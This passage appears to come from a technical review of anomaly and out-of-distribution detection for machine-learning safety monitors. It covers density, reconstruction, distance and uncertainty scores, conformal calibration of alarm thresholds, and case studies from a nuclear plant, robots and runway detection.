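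*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares several of these remedies using a flow called ResFlow. The table gives the remedies' AUROC for four of the ten pairs of image collections. CelebA contains faces, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST contains clothing.

| Score | CIFAR-10 normal, SVHN new | CIFAR-10 normal, CelebA new | MNIST normal, FashionMNIST new | SVHN normal, CIFAR-10 new |
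|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Typicality of likelihood | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Typicality of distance from centre | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

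The older corrections all help with house numbers, but each makes results worse on at least one other pair of datasets. A developer who doesn't know whether failures will look simpler or more complex than normal data cannot tell which correction to use.

Kim and Yoon's method compares each image with stored normal images, using features from a network pretrained on a large photograph collection. It adds more noise to less similar images, then computes the noisy image's likelihood under the flow. The method did well on all four pairs, but so did the similarity alone. Replacing the image with pure noise, with its strength still set by the similarity, worked about as well, so the flow contributes little on these pairs. When the researchers simulated a much weaker similarity signal, with an AUROC of about 0.76, adding the flow raised the result to between 0.78 and 0.82.

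Another response is to model features instead of pixels. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that this markedly improved flow-based detectors for industrial images. But even with features, a better density estimate does not necessarily improve detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, fitted Gaussian clusters to the features of a photograph classifier and found that detection steadily improved as they simplified the clusters' shapes, even though this made the fit worse.

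### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder g, which compresses an input x into a short code, and a decoder h, which estimates the input from that code. Training minimises the average of ‖x − h(g(x))‖² over the normal data, and the same squared error is the anomaly score for a new input. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear version, which keeps only the few directions in which normal data vary most. Some robot monitors use a related method, random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the outputs of a fixed random one and uses the prediction error as the score.

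The score depends on anomalies being harder to rebuild than normal inputs, but the training objective doesn't enforce this. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give a counterexample in which every normal point lies on the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. A one-number code can rebuild all of these points, but it also perfectly rebuilds a point a thousand times farther along the diagonal, which therefore scores zero. They prove that any detector based on PCA or a fully trained linear autoencoder has such blind spots arbitrarily far from the data. In their experiments, nonlinear autoencoders also had blind spots, both beyond the normal data and between separate groups of it.

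Shortening the code can also leave an autoencoder unable to rebuild normal data. Suppose a plant has two pumps and runs only one at a time, so normal flow readings are (a, 0) or (0, b). A linear autoencoder with a two-number code rebuilds every reading, including the abnormal (5, 5). With a one-number code, it cannot rebuild the normal readings of both pumps. A nonlinear autoencoder can, using one number, by encoding the difference between the two flows and decoding positive values as flow from the first pump and negative values as flow from the second. It rebuilds all normal readings exactly but turns (5, 5) into (0, 0), a squared error of 50.

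Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe both failures in these geometric terms. When the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 are normal, for instance, an autoencoder may rebuild a 1 well because it resembles a mixture of their strokes. Their remedy is to perturb a normal input s to get s̃, reconstruct s̃ as ŝ, and add this loss to the usual training objective:

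d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

Here d is a distance and α sets a margin. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the perturbed one. Training with this loss improved detection on standard benchmarks without labelled anomalies, but the guarantee covers only the regions that the perturbations reach. If the pump developer never simulates both pumps running, the detector may still miss that case.

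### Distance in a feature space

Distance methods often need no additional training. A developer passes the normal examples through a pretrained network, stores the resulting features e(x), and scores a new input by how far its features are from the stored ones. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest stored example, or to the k-th closest. Diers and Pigorsch (2022) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that this score is an indirect density estimate, because neighbours are far away where data are sparse. The score makes few assumptions about the shape of the normal data, but it may flag safe conditions that have few stored examples.

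The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal features form a roughly Gaussian cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

D(x) = √[ (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ) ]

If the normal data contain several classes, a new input's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance divides by the covariance, so a deviation counts for more in directions where normal data hardly vary.

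Suppose a machine has two bearings, and six normal readings of their temperatures in °C are (56, 57), (57, 56), (59, 61), (61, 59), (63, 64) and (64, 63). The mean is (60, 60). Each temperature has a variance of 8.67, and their covariance is 7.67 because the bearings warm and cool together. A new reading, A, has both bearings at 66 °C, and another, B, has one at 63 °C and the other at 57 °C.

| Score | A: (66, 66) | B: (63, 57) | Highest among normal readings |
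|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 8.49 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Distance to the nearest other normal reading | 3.61 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.10 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| PCA squared error, one direction kept | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Both scores that ignore covariance rank A as more anomalous, and neither scores B above the highest-scoring normal reading. The Mahalanobis distance reverses the ranking. Normal readings have a variance of 16.3 along the diagonal, where both temperatures rise together, but only 1 across it, so a six-degree difference between the bearings is much more unusual than both being equally warm. PCA also ranks B as more anomalous, but it gives A an anomaly score of zero because A lies exactly on the diagonal. The Mahalanobis ranking is better if the likely fault is a worn bearing, while plain distance is better if it is a cooling failure that heats both bearings.

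The covariance matrix is hard to estimate when there are many features and few examples. If there are no more examples than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the developer must simplify it or reduce the number of features first.

The features may also lack the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance, because the network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs and produced similar features for both. In larger photograph classifiers, keeping only the features most relevant to a particular kind of unfamiliar image raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the researchers needed examples of those images to choose the features, and features that helped with one kind could hurt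 with another.

### Uncertainty read from a trained classifier

If the monitored system is a classifier, its own outputs can provide a score. Training requires labels for the normal classes, such as types of road sign, but no examples of failure. The network produces one number zₖ per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training maximises the average log-probability of the correct class. The maximum softmax probability is the largest class probability pₖ, and one minus this value is the anomaly score. The energy score is −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ are the logits, and it is high when all the logits are low. Only the energy score distinguishes an input with logits (2, 0) from one with logits (12, 10). Both have a maximum probability of 0.88, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1, so the first input counts as less familiar.

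Both scores rely on unfamiliar inputs producing weaker or more evenly divided outputs. They can fail in two directions, because being unsure which class is right is different from being unsure whether any class is right. A normal photograph of a dog and a ball may split the classifier's output between two classes, while an unfamiliar object may share enough features with one class to produce a confident answer. When Li and colleagues tested 14 photograph classifiers with thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images, scores of this kind missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on that task, but the uncertainty scores missed over 92% of examples from a different, question-based task.

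Using all the class probabilities, not just the largest, can help. Diers and Pigorsch fitted an isolation forest to these probabilities. An isolation forest splits data at random and treats points that become isolated after few splits as anomalous. In their 2022 experiments, it detected unfamiliar images better than several established scores, particularly when the classifier was inaccurate. But no method that uses only the outputs can recover a difference that the classifier has discarded. Larger models trained on more varied data discard less, although Li and colleagues found that even with the largest model they tested, some errors remained that no score based on its features could remove.

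### Healthy data from a nuclear power plant

Ifeanyi and Coble (2025), in *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, compared three of these scores on real equipment. The Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey uses four pumps to circulate cooling water, and debris can clog the screens that protect them. The researchers tried to detect clogging in one screen from hourly readings of 69 signals, including pump pressures, motor and bearing temperatures, and the plant's output. Each sample covered ten days (240 hours) and so contained 16,560 numbers. The plant's maintenance records supplied 23 healthy and 7 faulty samples from early 2014, and 18 healthy and 4 faulty ones from early 2018.

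The first detector used PCA, keeping enough directions to explain 95% of the variance. The second was an autoencoder for time series. The third, called deep center encoding, resembles Deep SVDD. After a short warm-up, it fixes the centre at the average output for healthy samples, then trains the network to bring those outputs closer to it. The alarm threshold for each detector was the 98th percentile of its scores on held-out healthy samples. One sentence in the paper mentions training on faulty samples as well, but the rest of the paper, including the training formulas, describes training only on healthy ones.

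PCA, an autoencoder and deep center encoding all did very well when the training and test samples came from the same year. With samples from 2014 and 2018 combined, PCA misclassified one healthy and one faulty sample, while the two neural networks still did very well. The harder test was to train on samples from 2014 and test on samples from 2018, when the plant's operating conditions were different. PCA did worst overall. The autoencoder recognised most healthy samples but was poor at detecting faulty ones. Deep center encoding classified every sample correctly, but only after the researchers adjusted its threshold.

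They do not explain how they chose the new threshold. If they used the 2018 fault labels, the result shows that the distances separated healthy from faulty samples, but not that they could have chosen the threshold from healthy data alone. The test also included only four faults, and a detector that misses half of all faults would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Each faulty sample covered the five days before and the five days after the maintenance report, so the study shows that the detectors could recognise a clogging episode afterwards, but not that they could have warned the operators in time.

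## How is an alarm threshold set without failure examples?

A detector raises an alarm when its anomaly score crosses a threshold, which the developer must choose. The 98th-percentile threshold at Hope Creek was sensible, but it did not guarantee a limit on how often the detector would flag new healthy samples. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the false alarm rate has a proven limit, for any detector and any distribution of normal data.

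### From a score to an alarm

The developer sets aside n normal cases, called the calibration set, and computes the anomaly score of each. When a new case arrives with score s, the monitor computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at most α, the highest false alarm rate the developer will accept. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and three of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 4/100 = 0.04, which triggers an alarm at α = 5% but not at α = 1%. In effect, the threshold at α = 5% is the fifth-highest calibration score.

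Statisticians call p a conformal p-value. It is small when few normal cases look as strange as the new one. It is not the probability that the new case is safe, because that probability also depends on how common failures are and what they look like.

The calibration cases must be separate from the training data, because a detector usually gives lower scores to examples it trained on. A threshold based on those scores would be too low for new safe cases. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on robot monitoring, therefore uses half of the expert demonstrations to train the detector and the other half to calibrate it.

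### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new safe case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. If the new case is safe, it is therefore equally likely to hold any rank when all n + 1 scores are ordered from highest to lowest. Without ties, p is that rank divided by n + 1, so a false alarm requires the new case to rank in the top α(n + 1) places, rounded down, which has probability at most α. Ties can only increase p, so they cannot add false alarms.

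With 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, a new safe case triggers an alarm if its score ranks in the top 5 of all 100, which has a probability of exactly 5%. This holds however the detector computes its scores.

The two ones in the formula count the new case along with the calibration cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that p could otherwise be zero for an ordinary case. The difference matters in small samples. With 20 calibration cases, a developer who left out both ones would flag a new case when at most one calibration score was at least as high. A safe case would then cause an alarm if it ranked in the top two of 21, so the false alarm rate would be 9.5% instead of 5%.

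### How many normal cases are enough?

The smallest possible value of p is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% level needs at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer, p can never reach 0.05 and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 2% level, which corresponds to the 98th percentile used at Hope Creek, needs 49 cases, but the plant's records contained only 41 healthy samples. In the earlier example, where one run in 1,000 fails, half of all alarms were real at a false alarm rate of 0.09%. Guaranteeing that rate takes more than 1,100 normal runs.

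Even when the calibration set is large enough, the limit of α applies only to the false alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A developer has only one, and Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an unlucky set can make a monitor systematically worse than promised. For each calibration case, some share of all safe cases scores higher. If scores vary continuously, these shares are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, the developer's actual false alarm rate is the fifth-smallest share, which follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%.

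| Calibration cases | Lowest false alarm rate they can guarantee on average | Standard deviation of the realised rate at α = 5% | Chance that the realised rate exceeds 10% at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 199 | 0.5% | 1.5 points | 0.4% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.7 points | practically 0% |

A developer who wants more than an average guarantee can use a stricter level. With 99 calibration cases, raising an alarm only when p is at most 0.02 keeps the realised false-alarm rate at or below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets, but the monitor will catch fewer failures. Even with the threshold at the highest calibration score, a developer needs at least 59 calibration cases to have 95% confidence that the realised rate is at most 5%.

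Bates and colleagues adjust every p-value so that the false-alarm limit holds at all levels simultaneously, with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. These stronger guarantees require independent calibration cases, whereas the average bound requires only exchangeable ones. Frames from the same video are not independent, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand frames from separate drives.

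### Testing many items at once

A factory that checks 1,000 parts a day may care most about how many of the flagged parts are sound, since someone has to examine each one. The false discovery proportion is the share of flagged items that are safe, or zero if the monitor flags nothing. Its average is the false discovery rate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to limit the false discovery rate to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of the m items from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, and flags the k items with the smallest p-values. This limits the rate because flagging every item with a p-value of at most t should flag at most about mt safe items. If k items are flagged in total, the share of false discoveries among them is at most about mt/k, which equals q when t = qk/m.

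Controlling the false discovery rate across many items takes far more calibration data than testing one item. Suppose a factory accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. To flag a single part out of 1,000, that part's p-value must be at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With 99 cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the procedure flags either at least 100 parts or none. A handful of obviously broken parts would normally go unflagged, however high their scores.

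The items' p-values are not independent, because they all come from the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new item looks stranger than it should, and all the p-values tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration cases, the correlation between the p-values of two safe items is 1/(n + 2), or about 1% when n is 99.

This effect is small for any one pair of items, but it adds up over many pairs. Fisher's combination test, a standard test for whether a batch contains any anomaly, sums −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too large. The test assumes that the p-values are independent. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set and both are large, the shared calibration set makes the variance of the total about four times as large as the test assumes. A nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes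 20.5%, and for the worst tenth of calibration sets it is above 70%. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for this.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs no correction for this dependence. A high p-value for one safe item makes high p-values for the others more likely, and the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of positive dependence. But this control again holds only on average. In a batch with no failures, every alarm is false, so a false discovery rate of 10% allows up to one such batch in ten to produce alarms.

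Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, published in May 2026, instead bound the proportion in the batch at hand. The bound holds at every threshold simultaneously, so a developer can look at the results before choosing one. Their starting point is that the p-values of safe items depend only on how those items rank among the calibration cases. A computer can therefore simulate them without knowing anything about the data:

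1. Draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1, treat the first n as calibration scores, and compute p-values for the other m.
2. Record the share of these p-values that fall at or below each threshold t.
3. Repeat many times, and find a curve G(t) that the recorded shares stay below at every t in, say, 90% of the simulations.

With 90% confidence, at most m·G(t) safe items in the real batch of m items have p-values of t or less. Dividing m·G(t) by the number of items flagged gives the bound on the false discovery proportion. For example, suppose that G(0.01) is 2.5% for a batch of 1,000 items and that 80 of them have p-values of 0.01 or less. Then, with 90% confidence, at most 25 of the 80 (31%) are false discoveries.

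In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test items, a tenth of them anomalous, a refined version of the bound held at all thresholds in 96 of 100 repetitions, above the target of 90. It held in 92 of 100 repetitions on real data for a related task, choosing promising drug candidates. The researchers also used the drug data to imitate an analyst who keeps raising the Benjamini–Hochberg level until enough candidates pass. The final level understated the actual false discovery proportion, while the new bound stayed above it. Because the bound covers every threshold, it can be loose at the one the developer ends up using.

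### Monitoring a run from start to finish

A monitor tests a robot's or machine's run repeatedly, and each test can raise a false alarm. If a safe run has 100 independent steps and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The chance is somewhat lower when all the steps share a threshold set from a small calibration set. If the threshold is the highest of 99 calibration scores, a false alarm occurs when the highest of all 199 scores belongs to one of the 100 new steps, and the chance of this is about 50%. As the calibration set grows, the chance approaches 63% if the false alarm rate per step stays at 1%.

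Real steps are rarely independent, since each camera image looks much like the one before it, so the chance of a false alarm during a whole run is often lower than it would be with independent steps. A developer could allow for the worst case by dividing the permitted false alarm rate among the steps. To keep the rate at 1% per run, each of 100 steps would need a rate of 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases.

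Treating a whole run as one case requires far fewer calibration runs. The developer takes the highest anomaly score in each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from these maxima, as before. A safe run triggers an alarm at some step only if its maximum exceeds the threshold, and the chance of that is at most α. Römer and colleagues prove the bound this way. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. Nineteen successful runs are enough to limit the chance of a false alarm during a run to 5%, however many steps the run has.

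The drawback is that one constant threshold has to accommodate the most erratic moment of a normal run. Suppose that a robot's score is usually about 2 while it reaches for a cup but about 8 while it grips it. A threshold above 8 will miss a reach that goes wrong with a score of 5. A time-varying band solves this problem by comparing each moment with the same moment in other successful runs:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups, A and B.
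2. From group A, compute the average score μ(t) at each time t and a width s(t), which is larger where normal scores vary more.
3. For each run in group B, compute its largest standardised excess, D = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).
4. Sort the values of D and let h be the one in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of runs in group B.
5. In operation, raise an alarm the first time that score(t) exceeds μ(t) + h·s(t).

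The proof applies the same ranking argument to D. Group A fixes μ(t) and s(t) in advance, so the D of a new successful run is equally likely to have any rank among the D values of group B. If the width is 0.5 during the reach and 1 during the grip, and h is 3, the alarm thresholds are 3.5 and 11. The monitor now catches the bad reach. A poor choice of s(t) would make it less sensitive, but the false alarm bound would still hold.

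*ReAP* (2026), another robot-monitoring paper, uses about 30% of successful runs to compute the average and width and about 70% to set h. It also describes a version with a separate threshold for each stage of the task, which helps when runs differ in speed. Taking the maximum over the run is important. Römer and colleagues also tried a threshold that treated each time step separately, which was more sensitive but raised more false alarms.

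Suppose two monitors are used on the same run, each with a false alarm rate of at most α. If an alarm requires both to exceed their thresholds at the same time, the combined rate is also at most α, because this cannot happen more often than either monitor exceeds its threshold alone. If either monitor can trigger an alarm by itself, the rate can reach 2α.

Robot experiments often have too few calibration runs to guarantee their nominal false-alarm rate. In tests on physical robots, Xu and colleagues used 12 to 23 successful runs to set the band's width for a nominal rate of 5%. With 12 runs, even a band wide enough to contain all of them guarantees only a rate of at most 1/13, or 7.7%. Römer and colleagues had 10 calibration runs for each physical task, which cannot guarantee a rate below 9.1%.

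### What calibration does not guarantee

Conformal calibration does not limit the miss rate. A monitor that ignored its input and used a random number as the anomaly score would satisfy the 5% bound but catch only 5% of failures. A real detector can do worse. In the earlier example of a sensor whose failures cluster near its usual average, flagging extreme readings gave a 5% false alarm rate and caught fewer than 0.01% of failures. Calibration sets the threshold on the detector's ranking but cannot improve the ranking itself. Bounding the miss rate requires failures to test on.

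The false alarm bound also applies only on average across all safe conditions. If 90% of a car's safe driving is by day and 10% at night, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate overall could raise no false alarms by day but flag half of the safe night driving. A developer who knows which conditions matter can calibrate separately for each, but then needs 19 cases from each condition for a 5% level.

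Most seriously, the bound no longer holds if normal operation changes after calibration, because the new safe cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose safe sensor readings follow N(0, 1) during calibration and the monitor flags readings beyond ±1.96. If the sensor then drifts upwards by one unit without affecting safety, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 17%. More calibration data from before the drift would only make the estimate of the old threshold more precise. Song and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

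The effect can be much larger in practice. Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors on ordinary runs of physical robots, then changed the starting conditions, for instance by crumpling the towel the robot had to fold and putting a spatula beside it. Some of the monitors then flagged nearly every successful run, so the 5% limit no longer held. The researchers suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable, because the runs were often slow or jerky even though they succeeded.

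Robots routinely face new tasks for which no calibration runs exist. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates its thresholds on familiar tasks and applies them to new ones. Successful runs scored similarly in both, so the thresholds may well transfer, but the proof of the guarantee does not cover the new tasks. To restore the guarantee for a new task without any failures, the developer can keep the old μ(t) and s(t) and recompute h from 19 successful runs of that task.

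## Does detecting unusual inputs amount to detecting failures?

When researchers crumpled the towel that a robot had to fold, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run. The starting conditions were new, but the robot could handle them. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, also notes that successful runs can look different from the reference data. A detector of unusual inputs can also miss failures on inputs that look ordinary, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. For example, one network labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship.

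Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images. It is right on 95% of the 9,000 familiar ones and on 70% of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Unfamiliar | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| All images | 9,250 | 750 | 10,000 |

A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 1,000 unfamiliar images, so its AUROC for recognising unfamiliar inputs is 1. But it detects errors poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.66. It misses 450 of the 750 errors (60%), and 700 of its 1,000 alarms are false. A better anomaly score would not help, because the detector already separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly.

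Its alarms are somewhat informative, since the classifier is six times as likely to be wrong on an unfamiliar image as on a familiar one. But most errors occur on familiar images because there are so many of them.

### A perfect OOD detector tested on errors

Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which it gives the right answer. Out-of-model-scope detection flags the inputs outside this set, which are the model's errors. Retraining a model on the same data can change its scope without changing which inputs are out-of-distribution. The same one-class detectors can be used to detect either kind of input, so the two tasks differ in whether a tester checks the alarms against a list of unfamiliar inputs or a list of errors.

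To find out how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They used three image collections as normal data and paired each with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered subtly to cause errors. They tested two network designs on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios.

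On new classes, every alarm from the perfect detector was correct, because a network cannot give the right label to an object that isn't among its options. But the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It caught a smaller share on altered and adversarial images, and many of its alarms there were false because the networks had labelled the images correctly.

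The 93% figure depends heavily on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 7.5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If the test has equal numbers of both, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, the same detector catches 12%. New classes are probably rarer in most systems' inputs than in benchmarks, so a benchmark can make OOD detection look more useful than it would be in operation.

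Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching errors or on catching OOD inputs. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training data and flags whatever falls outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors. The researchers used the test labels to set thresholds for the other five monitors, so a developer with only normal data might not match those results.

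A network usually gets some of its own training images wrong, and those images are poor examples of safe operation. One of the networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. This step needs no failure examples beyond those already in the training set.

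### Evidence from other failure tests

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger benchmark. They ranked images by confidence, calculated the error rate among the images accepted at each threshold, and averaged these rates. Their tests included familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. No published method they tested beat the maximum softmax probability (the classifier's confidence in its top answer) across all these tests.

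For example, a network was trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into broad groups such as flowers, with one kind left out of each group, and then tested with those kinds included. The average error rate among accepted images was 7.0% with softmax confidence and 15.8% with Mahalanobis distance. When the test instead included CIFAR-10 images, which belonged to none of the network's classes, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, with 21.9% against 23.8%. Methods designed for OOD detection had their clearest advantage when the new images were very different from the training data.

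The difference between detecting unusual inputs and detecting failures can be large in a safety task. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied a network that finds people in photographs. Without a monitor, the network found 64.3% of them. With three OOD detectors, each tested separately with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the images the detector accepted. A monitor trained on images labelled by whether the network had missed anyone raised the figure to 84.5%. That monitor also used features from a second pretrained network, so the failure labels may not explain the whole gain.

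The trained monitor's advantage almost disappeared on cartoons, sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar images. There the network found 34.2% of the people in the images that the trained monitor accepted, and 32.8% in those that a nearest-neighbour OOD detector accepted. On sketches, the nearest-neighbour detector did better. Labelled failures from familiar conditions were very useful in those conditions, but other protection was still needed elsewhere.

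### Do the usual scores recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Guérin and colleagues show that OOD detection is the wrong goal for a failure monitor, even when the detection is perfect. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that common detectors also don't detect OOD inputs reliably, because their scores don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Feature distance measures how unusual a network's internal representation of the input is, and classifier uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known classes.

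Uncertainty scores separated familiar photographs of several known objects from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, they did no better than chance.

They then tested the usual remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Add feature distance and uncertainty together | Helped some models recognise textures, with no clear advantage on other image sets |
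| Train the classifier to be uncertain about sample outliers | Improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on images with an altered appearance by over 10% |
| Measure how far plausible models disagree | Became less useful as normal data increased, because the models came to agree |
| Add an "other" class | Worked only when new images resembled the examples of "other" used in training |
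| Use larger models and more data | Left over 5% error on a hard test, even with the largest model |
| Use a density model | A better fit to normal data did not reliably improve detection |

A few examples of unusual inputs may not be enough to train an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class but could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

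These results matter less for a failure monitor than they appear to. When a classifier is uncertain about a familiar photograph, an OOD test counts flagging the photograph as a mistake, even though the classifier may well be wrong about it. This helps explain why softmax confidence did so well in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. A confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar image is a problem in both OOD tests and failure-detection tests.

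Li and colleagues also point out a conflict between handling unusual conditions and detecting them. Developers often want a network to give the same answer in fog as in clear weather, but the closer it comes to doing so, the harder it is to tell from its output whether there is fog. This would be a defect in a fog detector, but it helps a network that reads road signs, which needs an alarm only when fog makes it misread them.

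A system can pursue both aims by scoring unfamiliarity and likely error separately and accepting an output only if both scores are satisfactory. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this with a CIFAR-100 classifier in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Adding an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to softmax confidence reduced the average error rate among accepted images from 36.8% to 32.1% when the test included images very different from the training data. With more similar images, it fell only from 20.3% to 19.8%. These figures use the best pair of thresholds for each test set, so a second score could not have made them worse. In a fairer test, the team chose thresholds on one kind of OOD image and applied them to another. Two scores still did better than one, but the F1 score rose only from 24.9% to 26.0%. This score combines the share of accepted outputs that are right with the share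 of familiar images that are accepted and labelled correctly. Choosing those thresholds also required OOD examples.

### Measuring safety and availability

A monitor can prevent every error by rejecting every input, but the system then does nothing useful. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that show both sides of this trade-off. Let S be a score for the safety of what follows an output, and M a score for progress on the system's task. Then, averaged over the conditions the system is designed for:

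- **Safety gain** is S with the monitor minus S without it.
- **Residual hazard** is S with a perfect model minus S with the real model and its monitor.
- **Availability cost** is M without the monitor minus M with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses these measures because they can weight errors differently, so missing a pedestrian in the road can count for more than missing one on the pavement. Safety gain can be negative, for instance if false alarms make a car brake sharply in fast traffic.

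The measures become simpler if every error is equally harmful and every rejection is safe. If the model is wrong on a share h of inputs, then

safety gain = h × (1 − miss rate)

residual hazard = h × miss rate

availability cost = (1 − h) × false alarm rate

The perfect OOD detector in the first table has a safety gain of 0.030, a residual hazard of 0.045 and an availability cost of 0.070. This means that for every 100 images, it stops 3 errors, lets 4.5 through and rejects 7 correct outputs.

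### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used the simplified measures to compare three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew its outline too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. The operating-conditions monitor used the aircraft's position and angle to check whether it was within the approach path the system was designed for. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are) and number of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor rejected outputs when the network's internal values fell outside boxes drawn around those of correct detections.

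The first test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The last column is calculated from the other results and gives the share of rejected images that the network got wrong.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
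| OOD inputs | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model errors | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The OOD monitor did little better than chance. It rejected 19.1% of images, for a safety gain of 0.041. The network was wrong on 20% of all images, so rejecting the same number at random would have given a safety gain of 0.039. The operating-conditions monitor was not much better. The error monitor achieved almost the same safety gain at less than half the availability cost.

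Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the safety gain from using all three was close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since the combined gain was 76% of the sum, while three monitors that rejected images independently at random, at the same rates, would have achieved about 85% of it.

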